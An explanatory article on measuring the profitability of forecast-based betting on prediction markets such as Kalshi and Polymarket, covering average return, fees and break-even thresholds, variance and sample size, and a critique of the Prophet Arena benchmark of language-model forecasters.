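# Evaluating a betting strategy built on forecasts: average return, break-even thresholds, confidence intervals and the Sharpe ratio

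## What does betting on a forecast involve, and what is the average return?

A prediction market is an exchange on which people trade claims about future events. The standard claim is a Yes or No contract, which costs between zero and one dollar. A Yes contract pays one dollar if the event occurs and nothing otherwise, and a No contract does the reverse. A contract with a 60% chance of paying a dollar is worth 60 cents on average, so traders commonly read the price as a probability. Anyone whose forecast differs from the price can bet on the difference, and the profit or loss over many such bets is a measure of how valuable the forecasts were. The simplest such measure is the average return, which is the average amount of money that comes back for each dollar staked.

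### Contracts, prices and odds

Kalshi, a federally licensed US exchange, matches a buyer of Yes with a buyer of No. According to Kalshi's *How are prices calculated?*, the two buyers together pay one dollar, which the winner collects. If Yes costs 60 cents, No costs 40 cents.

In live quotes, the prices of Yes and No can add up to more than a dollar. *Makers or Takers* (Bürgi, Deng and Whelan, 2026) shows the quotes on 7 May 2025 for a question about whether US consumer prices would rise by more than 0.3% in April. A Yes contract cost 32 cents and a No contract cost 72 cents, or 104 cents for the pair. The extra 4 cents is the bid-ask spread. Traders were bidding 28 cents for Yes, which is equivalent to offering No at 72 cents, but nobody was selling Yes for less than 32 cents. The usual simplification is to ignore the spread and use a single price, $q$ for Yes and $1-q$ for No. There were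 also questions about the same inflation figure with other thresholds. Each yes-or-no question is called a market, and a group of related markets is called an event.

Prophet Arena is a benchmark that a University of Chicago group built to test language models' forecasts on Kalshi questions. The university's *Breaking New Ground in Machine Learning and AI* describes one bet from it, in which the model o3-mini put Toronto FC's chance of winning at 30% when the market price was 11 cents. One dollar staked on Yes buys 1/0.11, or about 9.09, contracts (the simulation allows fractions of a contract). Toronto won and each contract paid a dollar, so the gross return, the money paid back per dollar staked, was 9.09. The net return, which subtracts the stake, was 8.09. The only other possible result was a losing bet, with a gross return of 0 and a net return of −1. The university chose this bet for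 a news story because it won, so the example shows how a bet works but is not evidence of forecasting skill.

Sports bettors express the same quantities as decimal or American odds. Decimal odds are the gross return on a winning bet, $1/q$, so Toronto stood at 9.09. For a contract under 50 cents, American odds give the profit on a 100-dollar stake, $+100(1-q)/q$. For a contract over 50 cents, they give the stake that would win 100 dollars, with a minus sign, $-100q/(1-q)$. Toronto was therefore +809, and the No side, at 89 cents, was −809 (1.12 in decimal odds). For the inflation market, Yes at 32 cents converts to 3.125 or +212.5, and No at 72 cents to 1.39 or −257.

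### How Prophet Arena turns forecasts into bets

In *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, Yang, Mahns and colleagues (2025) add 20 unresolved Kalshi events to the benchmark every day, choosing them for popularity, variety and recurrence. The outcomes aren't known yet, so they can't be in any model's training data. A search agent, GPT-4o with web access, gathers recent news on each event. Every model receives the same news and current Kalshi prices, and gives a probability $p$ for each market in the event. Each model forecasts several times, with each new forecast made halfway between the time of the previous one and the event's close.

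Because every model receives the same bundle, differences between models come from how they reason about the material and not from how well they search. The bundle also includes the market price that each model will bet against. Yang and colleagues found that models given only the market data forecast almost as well, on average, as models also given the news, so a forecast in Prophet Arena is partly a revision of the market price.

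The researchers excluded all forecasts from the last three hours before resolution. Traders absorb breaking news faster than the models do in that window (some sports markets stay open during the match), so a comparison would mostly measure access to live information. This left 1,367 events that had resolved before 11 October 2025, containing 72,136 markets, or roughly 53 per event. Sports made up 76% of the events.

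The betting rule is plain. In every market the simulated bettor stakes one dollar, however large or small the disagreement with the price. These are flat stakes. With $q_Y$ as the price of Yes and $q_N$ as the price of No, the bettor buys Yes if

$$\frac{p}{q_Y} \;\ge\; \frac{1-p}{q_N}$$

and No otherwise. For Toronto the left side was 0.30/0.11 = 2.73 and the right side 0.70/0.89 = 0.79, so the dollar went on Yes. When the two prices add up to a dollar, the condition reduces to something simpler: buy Yes if $p$ is at least $q$, and No if it is lower.

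The rule requires a bet in every market, even when the forecaster expects to lose money on either contract. With the inflation quotes of 32 and 72 cents, a forecaster who put the probability at 30% would expect to get back 94 cents from a dollar on Yes and 97 cents from a dollar on No. Prophet Arena mostly avoids this case by normalising the two prices so that they sum to one. The rule also needs a tie-breaking convention for the benchmark's market baseline, a reference forecaster that repeats the probability implied by the price, so that $p$ equals $q$ in every market. The convention determines which contract the baseline buys, and the conventions in the main text and the appendix of *LLM-as-a-Prophet* are opposite.

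### Why the rule maximises expected return

Let $p^*$ be the true probability of Yes, which nobody observes. A dollar buys $1/q$ Yes contracts. With probability $p^*$ each of them pays a dollar, and otherwise they all pay nothing, so the expected gross return is

$$p^* \cdot \frac{1}{q} + (1-p^*)\cdot 0 = \frac{p^*}{q}.$$

By the same argument, a dollar bet on No has an expected gross return of $(1-p^*)/(1-q)$. The Toronto bet had an expected gross return of 2.73 dollars per dollar staked if o3-mini's 30% was right, and exactly 1 dollar if the market's 11% was right.

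Now suppose that the bettor splits the dollar, putting a share $a$ on Yes and the rest on No. By the forecaster's own reckoning, the expected payback is

$$a\,\frac{p}{q} + (1-a)\,\frac{1-p}{1-q}.$$

This is a weighted average of two numbers, so it cannot exceed the larger one. The best choice is therefore to put the whole dollar on the side with the larger ratio, as the rule prescribes. If $p = p^*$, this choice also maximises the true expected return. An inexact forecast gives the same result as long as it falls on the same side of the price as the true probability, because under flat stakes the size of the gap between forecast and price does not affect the bet. The argument assumes a bettor who cares only about expected return, not risk; Yang and colleagues derive other ways of splitting the dollar for more cautious bettors.

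Subtracting the stake gives the expected net return on a Yes bet, $(p^*-q)/q$. The numerator is the edge, the true probability of the chosen outcome minus its price. *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* (Gu, Kagan and colleagues, 2026) uses the edge directly, since it is the expected profit on one contract before trading costs. The return is the edge divided by the price, so an edge of 5 cents gives a 50% return on a 10-cent contract but under 6% on a 90-cent one.

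### Five bets worked through

The bets below are invented. The forecaster follows the flat-stake rule in each market, and the last two columns show the results of staking one dollar and of buying one contract.

| Bet | Price of Yes | Forecast | Contract bought, and its cost | Outcome | Gross return on one dollar | Profit on one contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.30 | Yes, 0.20 | Yes | 1/0.20 = 5.00 | +0.80 |
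| 2 | 0.40 | 0.55 | Yes, 0.40 | No | 0 | −0.40 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.35 | No, 0.50 | Yes | 0 | −0.50 |
| 4 | 0.36 | 0.20 | No, 0.64 | Yes | 0 | −0.64 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.90 | Yes, 0.80 | Yes | 1/0.80 = 1.25 | +0.20 |
| Total | | | 2.54 | | 6.25 | −0.54 |
| Average | | | | | 1.25 | −0.108 |

The bettor spent 5 dollars and collected 6.25, so the average return is 6.25/5 = 1.25, a gain of 25%. Buying one contract in each market on the same five forecasts would instead have cost 2.54 dollars and paid 2 dollars, a loss of 54 cents, or about 11 cents per contract.

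The sign flips because the two averages weight the bets differently. A dollar buys five contracts at 20 cents but only 1.25 at 80 cents, so equal stakes give more weight to cheap contracts. Buying one contract per market puts more money on the expensive ones. Kalshi data show the same divergence. In the sample of more than 300,000 contract prices that Bürgi and colleagues analysed, traders as a group made exactly zero before fees, because every dollar one side lost the other side won. Yet the average return on individual contracts was −20%. Their worked figures suggest how this can happen. A 5-cent contract that wins 3% of the time loses 2 cents on average, or 40% of its price. A 95-cent contract that wins 98% of the time gains 3 cents on average, or about 3% of its price. Buying one of each gives an expected profit of one cent, while staking a dollar on each gives an expected loss of about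 18%.

Prophet Arena reports the equal-dollar average, and a few cheap winning bets can contribute much of it. In the table, bet 1 accounts for four-fifths of the total payout.

The mean, or average, of these five returns is 1.25. The standard deviation, which measures how far individual returns typically lie from the mean, is about 2.17. The standard error measures how far the mean would typically move if we repeated the exercise with new bets of the same kind. For independent bets, it is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of bets, which gives 2.17/√5, or about 0.97. With a standard error that large, an average return of 1.25 is compatible with a forecaster who is steadily losing money.

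### Why measure profit as well as accuracy

The usual measure of probabilistic forecasts is the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, with Yes coded as 1 and No as 0. A lower score is better. Yang and colleagues give the example of an event whose true probability is 0.6. A forecaster who gives 0.6 has an expected score of 0.24, and one who gives 1 has an expected score of 0.40, even though both consider Yes more likely and would be right equally often. In Prophet Arena, they average the score within each event first and then across events, so an event with a hundred markets counts the same as an event with one. They average returns across markets instead, which gives events with more markets more weight.

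A forecaster can be less accurate than the market and still make money, because profit depends on the price, which is not part of the Brier score. On the five invented bets, the forecaster came out 25% ahead with a Brier score of 0.373, even though the market prices, treated as forecasts, had a better score of 0.300.

Luck explains much of that result, but the Brier score and the average return can also rank forecasters differently in expectation. Yang and colleagues consider a market priced at 50 cents when the true probability is 0.6. One forecaster gives 0.45 and another gives 0.9. The first is closer to the truth and has the better expected Brier score, 0.2625 against 0.33. But the first buys No and gets back 80 cents per dollar on average, while the second buys Yes and gets back $1.20. Repeating the market price would have scored 0.25, better than either forecast. The second forecaster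 therefore makes money on average despite being less accurate than the market, because its forecast is on the same side of the price as the true probability. Gu and colleagues give a nearly identical example and treat turning accuracy into profit as a separate problem from forecasting.

Small differences in Brier score can also correspond to large differences in profit. In *Foresight Arena* (2026), a benchmark for AI forecasting agents on the exchange Polymarket, the expected advantage over a busy and well-calibrated market is only about 0.01 to 0.03 on the Brier scale. If a forecast equals the true probability $p^*$, its expected advantage over the price $q$ is $(p^*-q)^2$. An advantage of 0.01 then corresponds to an edge of 10 cents, which is an expected gain of 20% on a 50-cent contract. For a contract that costs 5 cents and has a true probability of 10%, the advantage is only 0.0025,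 but the expected gain is 100%.

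## What must a strategy earn to break even?

A bet breaks even when its expected payout equals its total cost. If the price $q$ is the only cost, a Yes contract with true probability $p^*$ has an expected profit of $p^*-q$, so it breaks even when the true probability equals the price. A 20-cent contract, for example, needs a 20% chance of paying out. Spreads, fees and the wait for the payout raise that threshold.

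A strategy that buys at different prices has no single break-even win rate. Suppose a bettor stakes a dollar on each of 100 contracts at 20 cents and 100 contracts at 80 cents, and wins half of the 200 bets. If the winners are 30 of the 20-cent contracts and 70 of the 80-cent contracts, the bettor collects $237.50, an average return of 1.19. If they are 10 of the 20-cent contracts and 90 of the 80-cent contracts, the bettor collects $162.50, an average return of 0.81.

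Sports bettors do quote a single break-even rate, because US bookmakers offer many bets at the same odds, −110. The bettor risks 110 dollars to win 100, so the required win rate $w$ solves

$$100\,w = 110\,(1-w), \qquad w = \frac{110}{210} = 52.38\%.$$

A bet at −110 is the same as buying a contract for 52.38 cents that pays a dollar if it wins. If both sides are at −110, buying both costs 104.76 cents and pays a dollar. Someone who picks sides at random in evenly matched games wins half the time and gets back 0.50/0.5238, or about 95.5 cents per dollar bet.

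### The spread creates a range with no good bet

A bid-ask spread has the same effect as the bookmaker's margin. In the inflation market described above, Yes cost 32 cents and No cost 72 cents. Yes was worth buying only for someone who put the probability of Yes above 32%, and No only for someone who put it below 28%. Anyone whose estimate fell between 28% and 32% had no reason to bet. The width of this range equals the spread, $q_Y+q_N-1$.

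InGame (2026), a news site on the betting industry, reports typical spreads of 1 or 2 cents in busy markets and 5 to 10 cents or more in thin ones. The same spread costs more per dollar staked on a cheap contract. If the spread is 2 cents and the true probability lies halfway between the bid and the ask, a buyer pays 51 cents for a contract worth 50, for an expected return of 0.98 per dollar staked. For a contract worth 5 cents, the buyer pays 6, and the expected return falls to 0.83.

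A trader can avoid paying the spread by posting an offer and waiting for someone to accept it. Exchanges call this trader the maker and whoever accepts the offer the taker. The maker gets a better price but may never get a trade.

### Fees

With a fee of $f$ per contract, the expected profit on a Yes contract is $p^*-q-f$, and the threshold is $q+f$. Kalshi filed a fee schedule with its US regulator that sets the taker's fee on an order of $C$ contracts at

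$$0.07 \times C \times q\,(1-q),$$

rounded up to the next cent, with no further charge at settlement. InGame listed the same formula in September 2026. The product $q(1-q)$ is the most the contract can earn, $1-q$, multiplied by the probability that the price implies, so Kalshi describes the fee as a percentage of expected earnings. Some markets have other rates. Contracts on the S&P 500 and Nasdaq-100 stock indices, for example, carry half the usual fee.

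For a 50-cent contract, the fee is 1.75 cents and the break-even threshold is 51.75%. This is equivalent to American odds of about −107, slightly better than a bookmaker's −110. But if a 2-cent spread raises the buyer's price to 51 cents, the threshold is 52.75%, slightly worse than −110.

Polymarket uses the same formula, but its rates depend on the subject. On its international platform, the taker rate is 5% in sports, elections, finance and technology; 1% in economics, weather, culture and most other political markets; and zero in geopolitics. Makers pay no fee. The table shows the thresholds for takers at the standard Kalshi rate and the two nonzero Polymarket rates, ignoring spreads and rounding.

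| Price of contract | Kalshi fee | Kalshi threshold | Kalshi fee as share of price | Polymarket threshold, 5% rate | Polymarket threshold, 1% rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 cents | 0.33 cents | 5.33% | 6.65% | 5.24% | 5.05% |
| 10 cents | 0.63 cents | 10.63% | 6.30% | 10.45% | 10.09% |
| 25 cents | 1.31 cents | 26.31% | 5.25% | 25.94% | 25.19% |
| 50 cents | 1.75 cents | 51.75% | 3.50% | 51.25% | 50.25% |
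| 75 cents | 1.31 cents | 76.31% | 1.75% | 75.94% | 75.19% |
| 90 cents | 0.63 cents | 90.63% | 0.70% | 90.45% | 90.09% |
| 95 cents | 0.33 cents | 95.33% | 0.35% | 95.24% | 95.05% |

Until 20 November 2026, Polymarket charged 5% in economics and 4% in all of politics outside geopolitics. The current rates lowered the break-even threshold for a 50-cent economics contract from 51.25% to 50.25% and raised it for a 50-cent election contract from 51% to 51.25%. A simulation of past trades should use the fees in force at the time of each trade.

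Measured in cents per contract, the Kalshi fee peaks at a price of 50 cents. Measured against the stake, it is $0.07(1-q)$, which is highest for the cheapest contracts. A hundred dollars' worth of 90-cent contracts incurs 70 cents in fees, while a hundred dollars' worth of 10-cent contracts incurs $6.30. The same expression gives the break-even level for a simulation that leaves fees out. Under flat stakes, if the contracts bought have an average price of $\bar{c}$, the average return has to reach

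$$1 + 0.07\,(1-\bar{c})$$

before a taker on Kalshi would have made money. At an average price of 50 cents that is 1.035.

A flat fee takes a much larger share of the stake on cheap contracts. The broker Robinhood charges 2 cents per contract at any price, according to InGame, which raises the break-even threshold for a 5-cent contract to 7%. Kalshi used to charge makers a flat quarter of a cent in some markets, which was a quarter of the stake on a 1-cent contract, as InGame pointed out. Kalshi's maker fee now follows the same curve as its taker fee, at a quarter of the rate. Only some markets have a maker fee, according to Kalshi's *Fees*. Where it applies, a maker who buys at 50 cents needs a win probability of 50.44% to break even.

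Very small orders cost a little more than the formula implies. Under Kalshi's *Fee Rounding*, an ordinary customer's balance must be a whole number of cents after each trade, and Kalshi rounds against the customer. Someone who buys a single 50-cent contract pays 52 cents, so the break-even threshold is 52%. Selling a contract before the market resolves means paying a second fee and usually the spread again.

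Fees widen the range of forecasts that justify no bet. In the inflation market, a taker would need to forecast a probability above 33.5% to buy Yes or below 26.6% to buy No.

### Money locked up until resolution

A contract pays nothing until the market resolves, and the money could have earned interest in the meantime. If the bettor could get an annual rate $r$ elsewhere, the exchange pays a rate $s$ on money in open positions, and the market resolves in $T$ years, the threshold becomes

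$$p^* = (q+f)\,\bigl(1+(r-s)\,T\bigr).$$

If money could earn 4% a year elsewhere and the exchange pays no interest, a one-week wait raises the break-even probability of a 50-cent Kalshi contract from 51.75% to only 51.79%, but a one-year wait raises it to 53.8%. Waiting hurts favourites most because they have little to gain. A 95-cent contract that resolves in a year would need a true probability of 99.1% to break even.

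Kalshi does pay interest, including on open positions. InGame puts the rate at 3.25% to 4% a year. At 3.25%, the thresholds for a one-year wait fall to 52.1% and 96.0%. InGame reports that Polymarket pays no interest on balances. For a benchmark made up mostly of sports events, the cost of waiting is usually tiny.

### What an uninformed bettor gets back

Keeping the money gives a return of exactly 1, so betting is worthwhile only if it returns more than 1 on average. A forecast can still be useful below that level, because a bettor who knows nothing typically gets back less than 1. A forecaster with an average return of 0.95, for example, may have real information but not enough to make a profit.

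Costs can make a random bettor lose money on average. A bettor who flips a coin between Yes and No, with both at 50 cents, gets back about 97 cents per dollar after Kalshi's fee. Mispricing can also cause a loss, even in a simulation with no costs. If every price $q$ equalled the true probability $p^*$, every bet would have an expected return of $p^*/q = 1$, and the coin-flipper would break even. But with the 5-cent contract described earlier, which wins only 3% of the time, a dollar on Yes returns 60 cents on average and a dollar on No, at 95 cents, returns 0.97/0.95, or about $1.02, so the coin-flipper averages 81 cents.

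Kalshi's prices have errors in this direction. In the data that Bürgi and colleagues analysed, buyers of contracts under 10 cents lost more than 60% of their money on average, while buyers of contracts above 50 cents made small gains. Economists call this pattern the favourite-longshot bias, and it has long been known in horse racing.

The bias makes the thresholds for cheap contracts harder to reach than they look. A 5-cent contract needs a 5.33% chance of winning to break even after the Kalshi fee. If such contracts typically win 3% of the time, a forecaster has to find ones about 1.8 times as likely to win as is typical. Under the same assumption, a 95-cent contract would win 97% of the time and need only 95.33%, so a bettor could profit without any forecasting skill. But a wide spread would wipe out that margin, which is under 2 cents.

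Estimates for parlays give a rough idea of how much ordinary bettors lose on longer odds. A parlay combines several predictions into one bet that pays only if all of them come true. EconoTimes' *Kalshi Parlay Fees Estimated at $400 Million, Net Losses About $609 Million* (2026) covers about $7.1 billion of parlays placed since September 2025. Fees and losses together come to roughly 14% of the money staked, an average return of about 0.86. This average gives larger bets more weight, unlike the flat-stake average, and is not broken down by price.

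*PredictionMarketBench* (Arora and Malpani, 2026) tested random betting directly. It replayed Kalshi's order books for four events from January 2026 and had a program place small orders on random sides. After spreads and fees, the program lost $5.13 on 83 contracts, or about 6 cents per contract. It placed only 45 orders, so luck could account for much of the loss.

### Prophet Arena's returns

Yang and colleagues published Prophet Arena results for 23 models and model variants on events that resolved before 11 October 2025, and none reached an average return of 1. Developers have since replaced most of these models with newer ones, and some models tested in 2026 did make money.

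| Forecaster | Average return | Rank out of 24 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.982 | 1 |
| GPT-4o | 0.970 | 2 |
| Kimi-K2 | 0.966 | 3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.963 | 4 |
| o3 | 0.959 | 5 |
| GPT-5 (High) | 0.943 | 6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.909 | 7 |
| Market baseline | 0.899 | 10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (reasoning) | 0.883 | 15 |
| Grok-4 | 0.864 | 21 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.805 | 24 |

Nine models did better than the market baseline and fourteen did worse, although the uncertainty around many of these figures is larger than the gaps between them. The paper's main text describes GPT-5 as the top-ranked model, which is true only among the five models it highlights. Four of those five are proprietary. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 beat the baseline on market return, but Grok-4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash did not, so the published numbers don't support the paper's claim that the leading proprietary models consistently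 outperform it.

The simulation charges no fees and removes the spread by normalising prices, so costs cannot explain why the returns are below 1. Since accurate prices would give every strategy an expected return of 1, the shortfall must come from mispriced contracts, bad luck or both. A real trader would have done worse, because at an average contract price of 50 cents, Kalshi's fee alone would have taken another 3.5 cents per dollar staked.

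Prophet Arena requires a model to bet on every market, so it stakes a full dollar on a 50-cent contract even when the forecast is 50.1%. A trader who can abstain would bet on a 50-cent Kalshi contract only if the forecast was above 51.75% or below 48.25%. The models also see the market price before they forecast, so some of their disagreements with it are likely to be small.

This could make a model with a valuable skill look unprofitable. A model that averages 1.20 in the tenth of markets where it has a real edge, and 0.90 in the rest, would average 0.93 overall. If it bet only where it had the edge, each dollar it staked would return 1.20 on average. The published averages cannot show whether any model was in this position. To find out, a researcher would have to fix the rule for abstaining in advance, because anyone can find a profitable subset of bets once the outcomes are known.

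The other feature is that the market baseline's bets depend entirely on how ties are broken. The main text of Yang and colleagues' paper breaks ties by buying Yes, but the appendix that derives the rule breaks them by buying No. The baseline therefore buys either Yes everywhere or No everywhere, or a mixture if rounding errors in the computer's arithmetic break some of the ties. For the 5-cent contract that wins 3% of the time, the same forecast gives an expected return of 0.60 if ties are broken by buying Yes and 1.02 if they are broken by buying No.

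The 0.899 therefore doesn't measure the accuracy of the market's prices or the return of a bettor who picks sides at random. The same appendix also shows this with its formula for a bettor with any aversion to risk, however slight, which splits the dollar between Yes and No instead of staking it all on one side. When the forecast equals the price, the formula puts $q$ dollars on Yes and $1-q$ on No. The payback is $q/q$ if the event occurs and $(1-q)/(1-q)$ if it does not, which is one dollar either way. Under that rule the market baseline would have scored 1.000 in every market, which is higher than the return published for any of the 23 models under the all-or-nothing rule.

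## Why does the average return swing so widely?

The average returns that Yang and colleagues published range from 0.805 to 0.982, and much of the spread could be luck. A winning bet on a cheap contract pays many times the stake, so the average over even a few thousand bets can depend heavily on how many of those bets won.

### The variance of a single bet

A dollar staked on Yes pays back either $1/q$ or nothing, with a mean of $p^*/q$. The mean of the squared return is $p^*/q^2$. The variance, which is the square of the standard deviation, is the mean of the square minus the square of the mean:

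$$\frac{p^*}{q^2} - \left(\frac{p^*}{q}\right)^2 = \frac{p^*(1-p^*)}{q^2}.$$

The standard deviation is therefore $\sqrt{p^*(1-p^*)}/q$. At a fair price, where $p^*=q$, it simplifies to $\sqrt{(1-q)/q}$.

*Establishing a performance edge in P2P betting* (Donovan, Bleak and Caneco, 2019) gives the same result in bettors' terms, with the variance of a fair one-unit bet equal to its decimal odds minus 1. A 50-cent contract has decimal odds of 2 and variance of 1, while a 5-cent contract has odds of 20 and variance of 19. The table shows the standard deviation at five prices and the standard error of the average return after different numbers of independent bets.

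| Price of contract | Standard deviation of one bet | Standard error, 100 bets | Standard error, 1,000 bets | Standard error, 10,000 bets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 cents | 4.36 | 0.436 | 0.138 | 0.044 |
| 11 cents | 2.84 | 0.284 | 0.090 | 0.028 |
| 50 cents | 1.00 | 0.100 | 0.032 | 0.010 |
| 80 cents | 0.50 | 0.050 | 0.016 | 0.005 |
| 95 cents | 0.23 | 0.023 | 0.007 | 0.002 |

After 1,000 fair bets at 5 cents, chance alone could easily produce an average return anywhere from about 0.73 to 1.27. At 95 cents, the range narrows to about 0.99 to 1.01.

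The variances of independent bets add up, so a few cheap contracts can account for most of the variance in a mixed record. Ninety bets at 50 cents and ten at 5 cents have a total variance of 90 + 190 = 280, so the ten cheap bets contribute about two-thirds of the variance with a tenth of the money. The standard error of the average return is √280/100, or 0.167, compared with 0.100 if all hundred contracts had cost 50 cents.

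Real trades show the same contrast. *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* (Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe, 2026) analysed Polymarket purchases from November 2022 to March 2026. Purchases below 10 cents lost 19.35% of the money paid, but the 95% confidence interval, a range of values compatible with the data, ran from a loss of 46.99% to a gain of 8.30%. Purchases at 90 cents or more gained 0.83%, with an interval of 0.60% to 1.07%. The interval was wider for the cheap purchases even though there were more of them, about 100 million against 59 million. Cheap sports contracts alone gained an estimated 18%, with an interval from a loss of 75% to a gain of 111%.

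### How many bets it takes

Suppose that a strategy has a true expected return of 1.05, a gain of 5% before costs. A common test asks whether the observed average lies more than 1.96 standard errors from 1, which would happen by luck only 5% of the time. The expected gain equals 1.96 standard errors when the number of bets is

$$n = \left(\frac{1.96}{0.05}\right)^2 \frac{1-q}{q} \approx 1{,}537 \times \frac{1-q}{q}.$$

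The formula gives about 1,540 bets at 50 cents, 12,400 at 11 cents and 29,200 at 5 cents. It uses the variance of a fairly priced bet, which is close enough for a gain this small at these prices. The number of bets depends only on the Sharpe ratio, which is the expected gain divided by the standard deviation.

Even with that many bets, the test would miss the gain about half the time. The expected average equals the threshold, so the observed average is about as likely to fall below it as above. Researchers usually want at least an 80% chance of detecting a real effect (80% power). This requires an expected gain 0.84 standard errors above the threshold, or 2.80 standard errors in all. Because the standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of bets, reaching 80% power takes (2.80/1.96)² ≈ 2.04 times as many bets, or roughly 3,140 at 50 cents and 59,700 at 5 cents.

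A larger gain takes far fewer bets to detect. In *Are You Good or Just Up?*, the trader and blogger whirligigbear considers someone who wins 55% of the time on 50-cent contracts, an expected gain of 10%. With a one-sided test, which checks only for gains and so has a lower threshold, detecting that gain takes 617 bets for 80% power and 853 for 90%. At ten independent bets a month, 617 bets would take more than five years.

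The large number of bets needed for cheap contracts assumes a fixed percentage gain. A 5% return requires an edge of 2.5 cents on a 50-cent contract but only a quarter of a cent on a 5-cent one. If the edge on the 5-cent contract were also 2.5 cents, the expected return would be 50%, and the gain would equal 1.96 standard errors after about 430 bets, even with the higher variance. So small percentage gains are hard to detect on cheap contracts, but a large misjudgement by the market can show up fairly quickly.

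Noise can also make a worthless strategy look good. Donovan and colleagues simulated a trader with no edge who accepted other people's bets at decimal odds of 40, which is equivalent to selling Yes contracts at 2.5 cents. After 1,000 bets, the trader had a 32.9% chance of showing a profit of at least 10% of the other side's stakes. With a mix of odds averaging 6, the chance fell to 7.6%. When the trader with mixed odds had a real edge of 10%, a test detected it only 24.4% of the time with 1,000 bets, but more than 90% of the time with 10,000.

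Scoring the forecasts instead of the bets also requires a large sample. *Foresight Arena* calculates that about 350 independent predictions are enough to detect a score gap of 0.02 with 80% power, when forecasts typically differ from the price by 15 percentage points. A gap that size implies an edge of about 14 cents, or a 28% return on 50-cent contracts, which the same kind of test could detect with about 80 bets. The score gap takes more data to detect because, with forecasts 15 points from the price, it is positive only if the edge exceeds 7.5 cents, while a profit before costs requires only an edge above zero.

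### One long-shot win

A single result can change the average return a lot. The Toronto FC bet paid $9.09, which adds 0.091 to the average over 100 bets. That is enough to raise the average to 1.04 when it would have been 0.95 if Toronto had lost.

The same win adds only 0.0067 to the average return over 1,367 bets, one for each event in Prophet Arena's dataset. Two such wins would still cover the 0.012 gap between Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-4o, the top two models by average return. Yang and colleagues report that most events brought the models little or no gain, while a few brought outsized returns.

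Toronto's win is also weak evidence that o3-mini's forecast was better than the market's. A win was 2.7 times as likely under o3-mini's forecast of 30% as under the market's 11%, but a handful of long-shot losses would cancel that evidence.

Prophet Arena averages over all 72,136 markets, so one win adds only about 0.0001 to the average. The noise would be small if every market were an independent trial, but the markets come in groups, and many of the bets in a group win or lose together.

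### Bets that win and lose together

Some matches cannot end in a draw and have one market on each team. A forecaster who thinks the first team is more likely to win than the market implies buys Yes on that team and No on its opponent. Both bets win or both lose, so the second adds no new information about the forecaster. Similarly, someone who buys Yes on inflation above 0.2%, 0.3% and 0.4% wins all three bets if inflation is above 0.4%. Dependence between bets can also reduce the noise. A bettor who buys Yes on two candidates in the same election can win at most one of the bets, so the results partly offset each other.

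Repeated forecasts of one question create the same problem. A model that buys Yes on Monday and again on Thursday has made two bets on a single outcome. In *Belief Propagation in LLM World Models*, Khandoga, Kostiuk and colleagues (2026) collected about 93,000 predictions from four models on 111 Polymarket questions about Ukraine. The models made predictions at about eight dates per question, and the periods covered by neighbouring predictions overlapped by about 44%. The researchers therefore treated each question, not each prediction, as one independent observation when comparing models.

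Separate events can depend on the same news. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, imagine someone in 2023, when the presidential election looks 50-50, forecasting US politics in 2025. If the forecaster assumes one winner and bases every other answer on that guess, the result depends mostly on the election, however many questions there are. The forecaster has an even chance of an excellent or a terrible record.

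Survey statisticians measure the cost of such grouping with the design effect. Suppose that bets come in groups of $m$, all with the same variance, and that $\rho$ is the correlation between the returns of two bets in the same group. The variance of the average is then larger than for independent bets by a factor of

$$1 + (m-1)\rho.$$

In the design effect, $1 + (m-1)\rho$, the 1 is each bet's own variance, and the second term comes from its correlation $\rho$ with the $m-1$ other bets in its group. Dividing the number of bets by the design effect gives the number of independent bets that would be equally informative. Prophet Arena has 72,136 markets across 1,367 events, or about 52.8 per event. If the correlation is 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 51.8 × 0.1 = 6.18, so the 72,136 markets are as informative as about 11,700 independent bets.

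$\rho$ has to be estimated from data. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) measured it for two other AI benchmarks and found about 0.74 for mathematics problems generated from the same template and 0.037 for programming tasks from the same software project. Correlations between betting returns could be quite different, but these figures show how much $\rho$ depends on the kind of grouping.

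| Correlation within an event | Design effect | Equivalent independent bets | Standard error multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 72,136 | 1 |
| 0.037 | 2.9 | 24,700 | 1.7 |
| 0.1 | 6.2 | 11,700 | 2.5 |
| 0.74 | 39.3 | 1,840 | 6.3 |
| 1 | 52.8 | 1,367 | 7.3 |

These figures are probably too optimistic for any given positive correlation, because they assume that all events are the same size. When sizes vary, large events count for more, so $m$ should be the sum of the squared sizes divided by the sum of the sizes. For example, two events with 5 and 101 markets have an average size of 53, but $m$ should be about 96. The 1,367 figure is also not a lower limit, because different events can depend on the same team or the same news.

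Ignoring the grouping of markets by event makes results look far more certain than they are. When Qiu drew 100 mathematics problems from only ten templates, 95% confidence intervals contained the true score just 51% of the time. One way to avoid this in betting data is to resample whole events instead of single markets.

Grouping can also change the average itself. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe found that Polymarket purchases below 10 cents lost 6.30% when every market had equal weight but gained 4.09% when every event had equal weight. Neither confidence interval included zero. Events with many markets tended to have worse returns on these contracts, and they dominated the market-weighted average. Large events could skew Prophet Arena's average in the same way.

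### Comparing the entry price with the closing price

One way to reduce the noise is to evaluate bets without using their outcomes. Sports bettors do this with closing line value, which compares the price they paid with the closing price, the last one available before the match begins. For a contract, it is the closing price divided by the entry price, minus 1. Someone who buys at 40 cents and sees the price close at 44 has a closing line value of 10%, whether or not the contract pays out.

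Let $c$ be the closing price, and suppose that it equals the probability of Yes given everything known at that point. On average $c$ then equals $p^*$, the probability when the bettor bought, so $c/q$ has the same expected value as the gross return. But the variance of the gross return splits into two parts:

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(c)}{q^2} + \frac{\mathrm{E}[c(1-c)]}{q^2}.$$

Part of the variance in a bet's return comes from price movements before the close, and the rest comes from the uncertainty that remains when the match starts. Closing line value contains only the first part. If a 50-cent contract is equally likely to close at 45 or 55 cents, the two parts are 0.01 and 0.99. Using closing line value instead of the return therefore reduces the standard deviation from 1.0 to 0.1.

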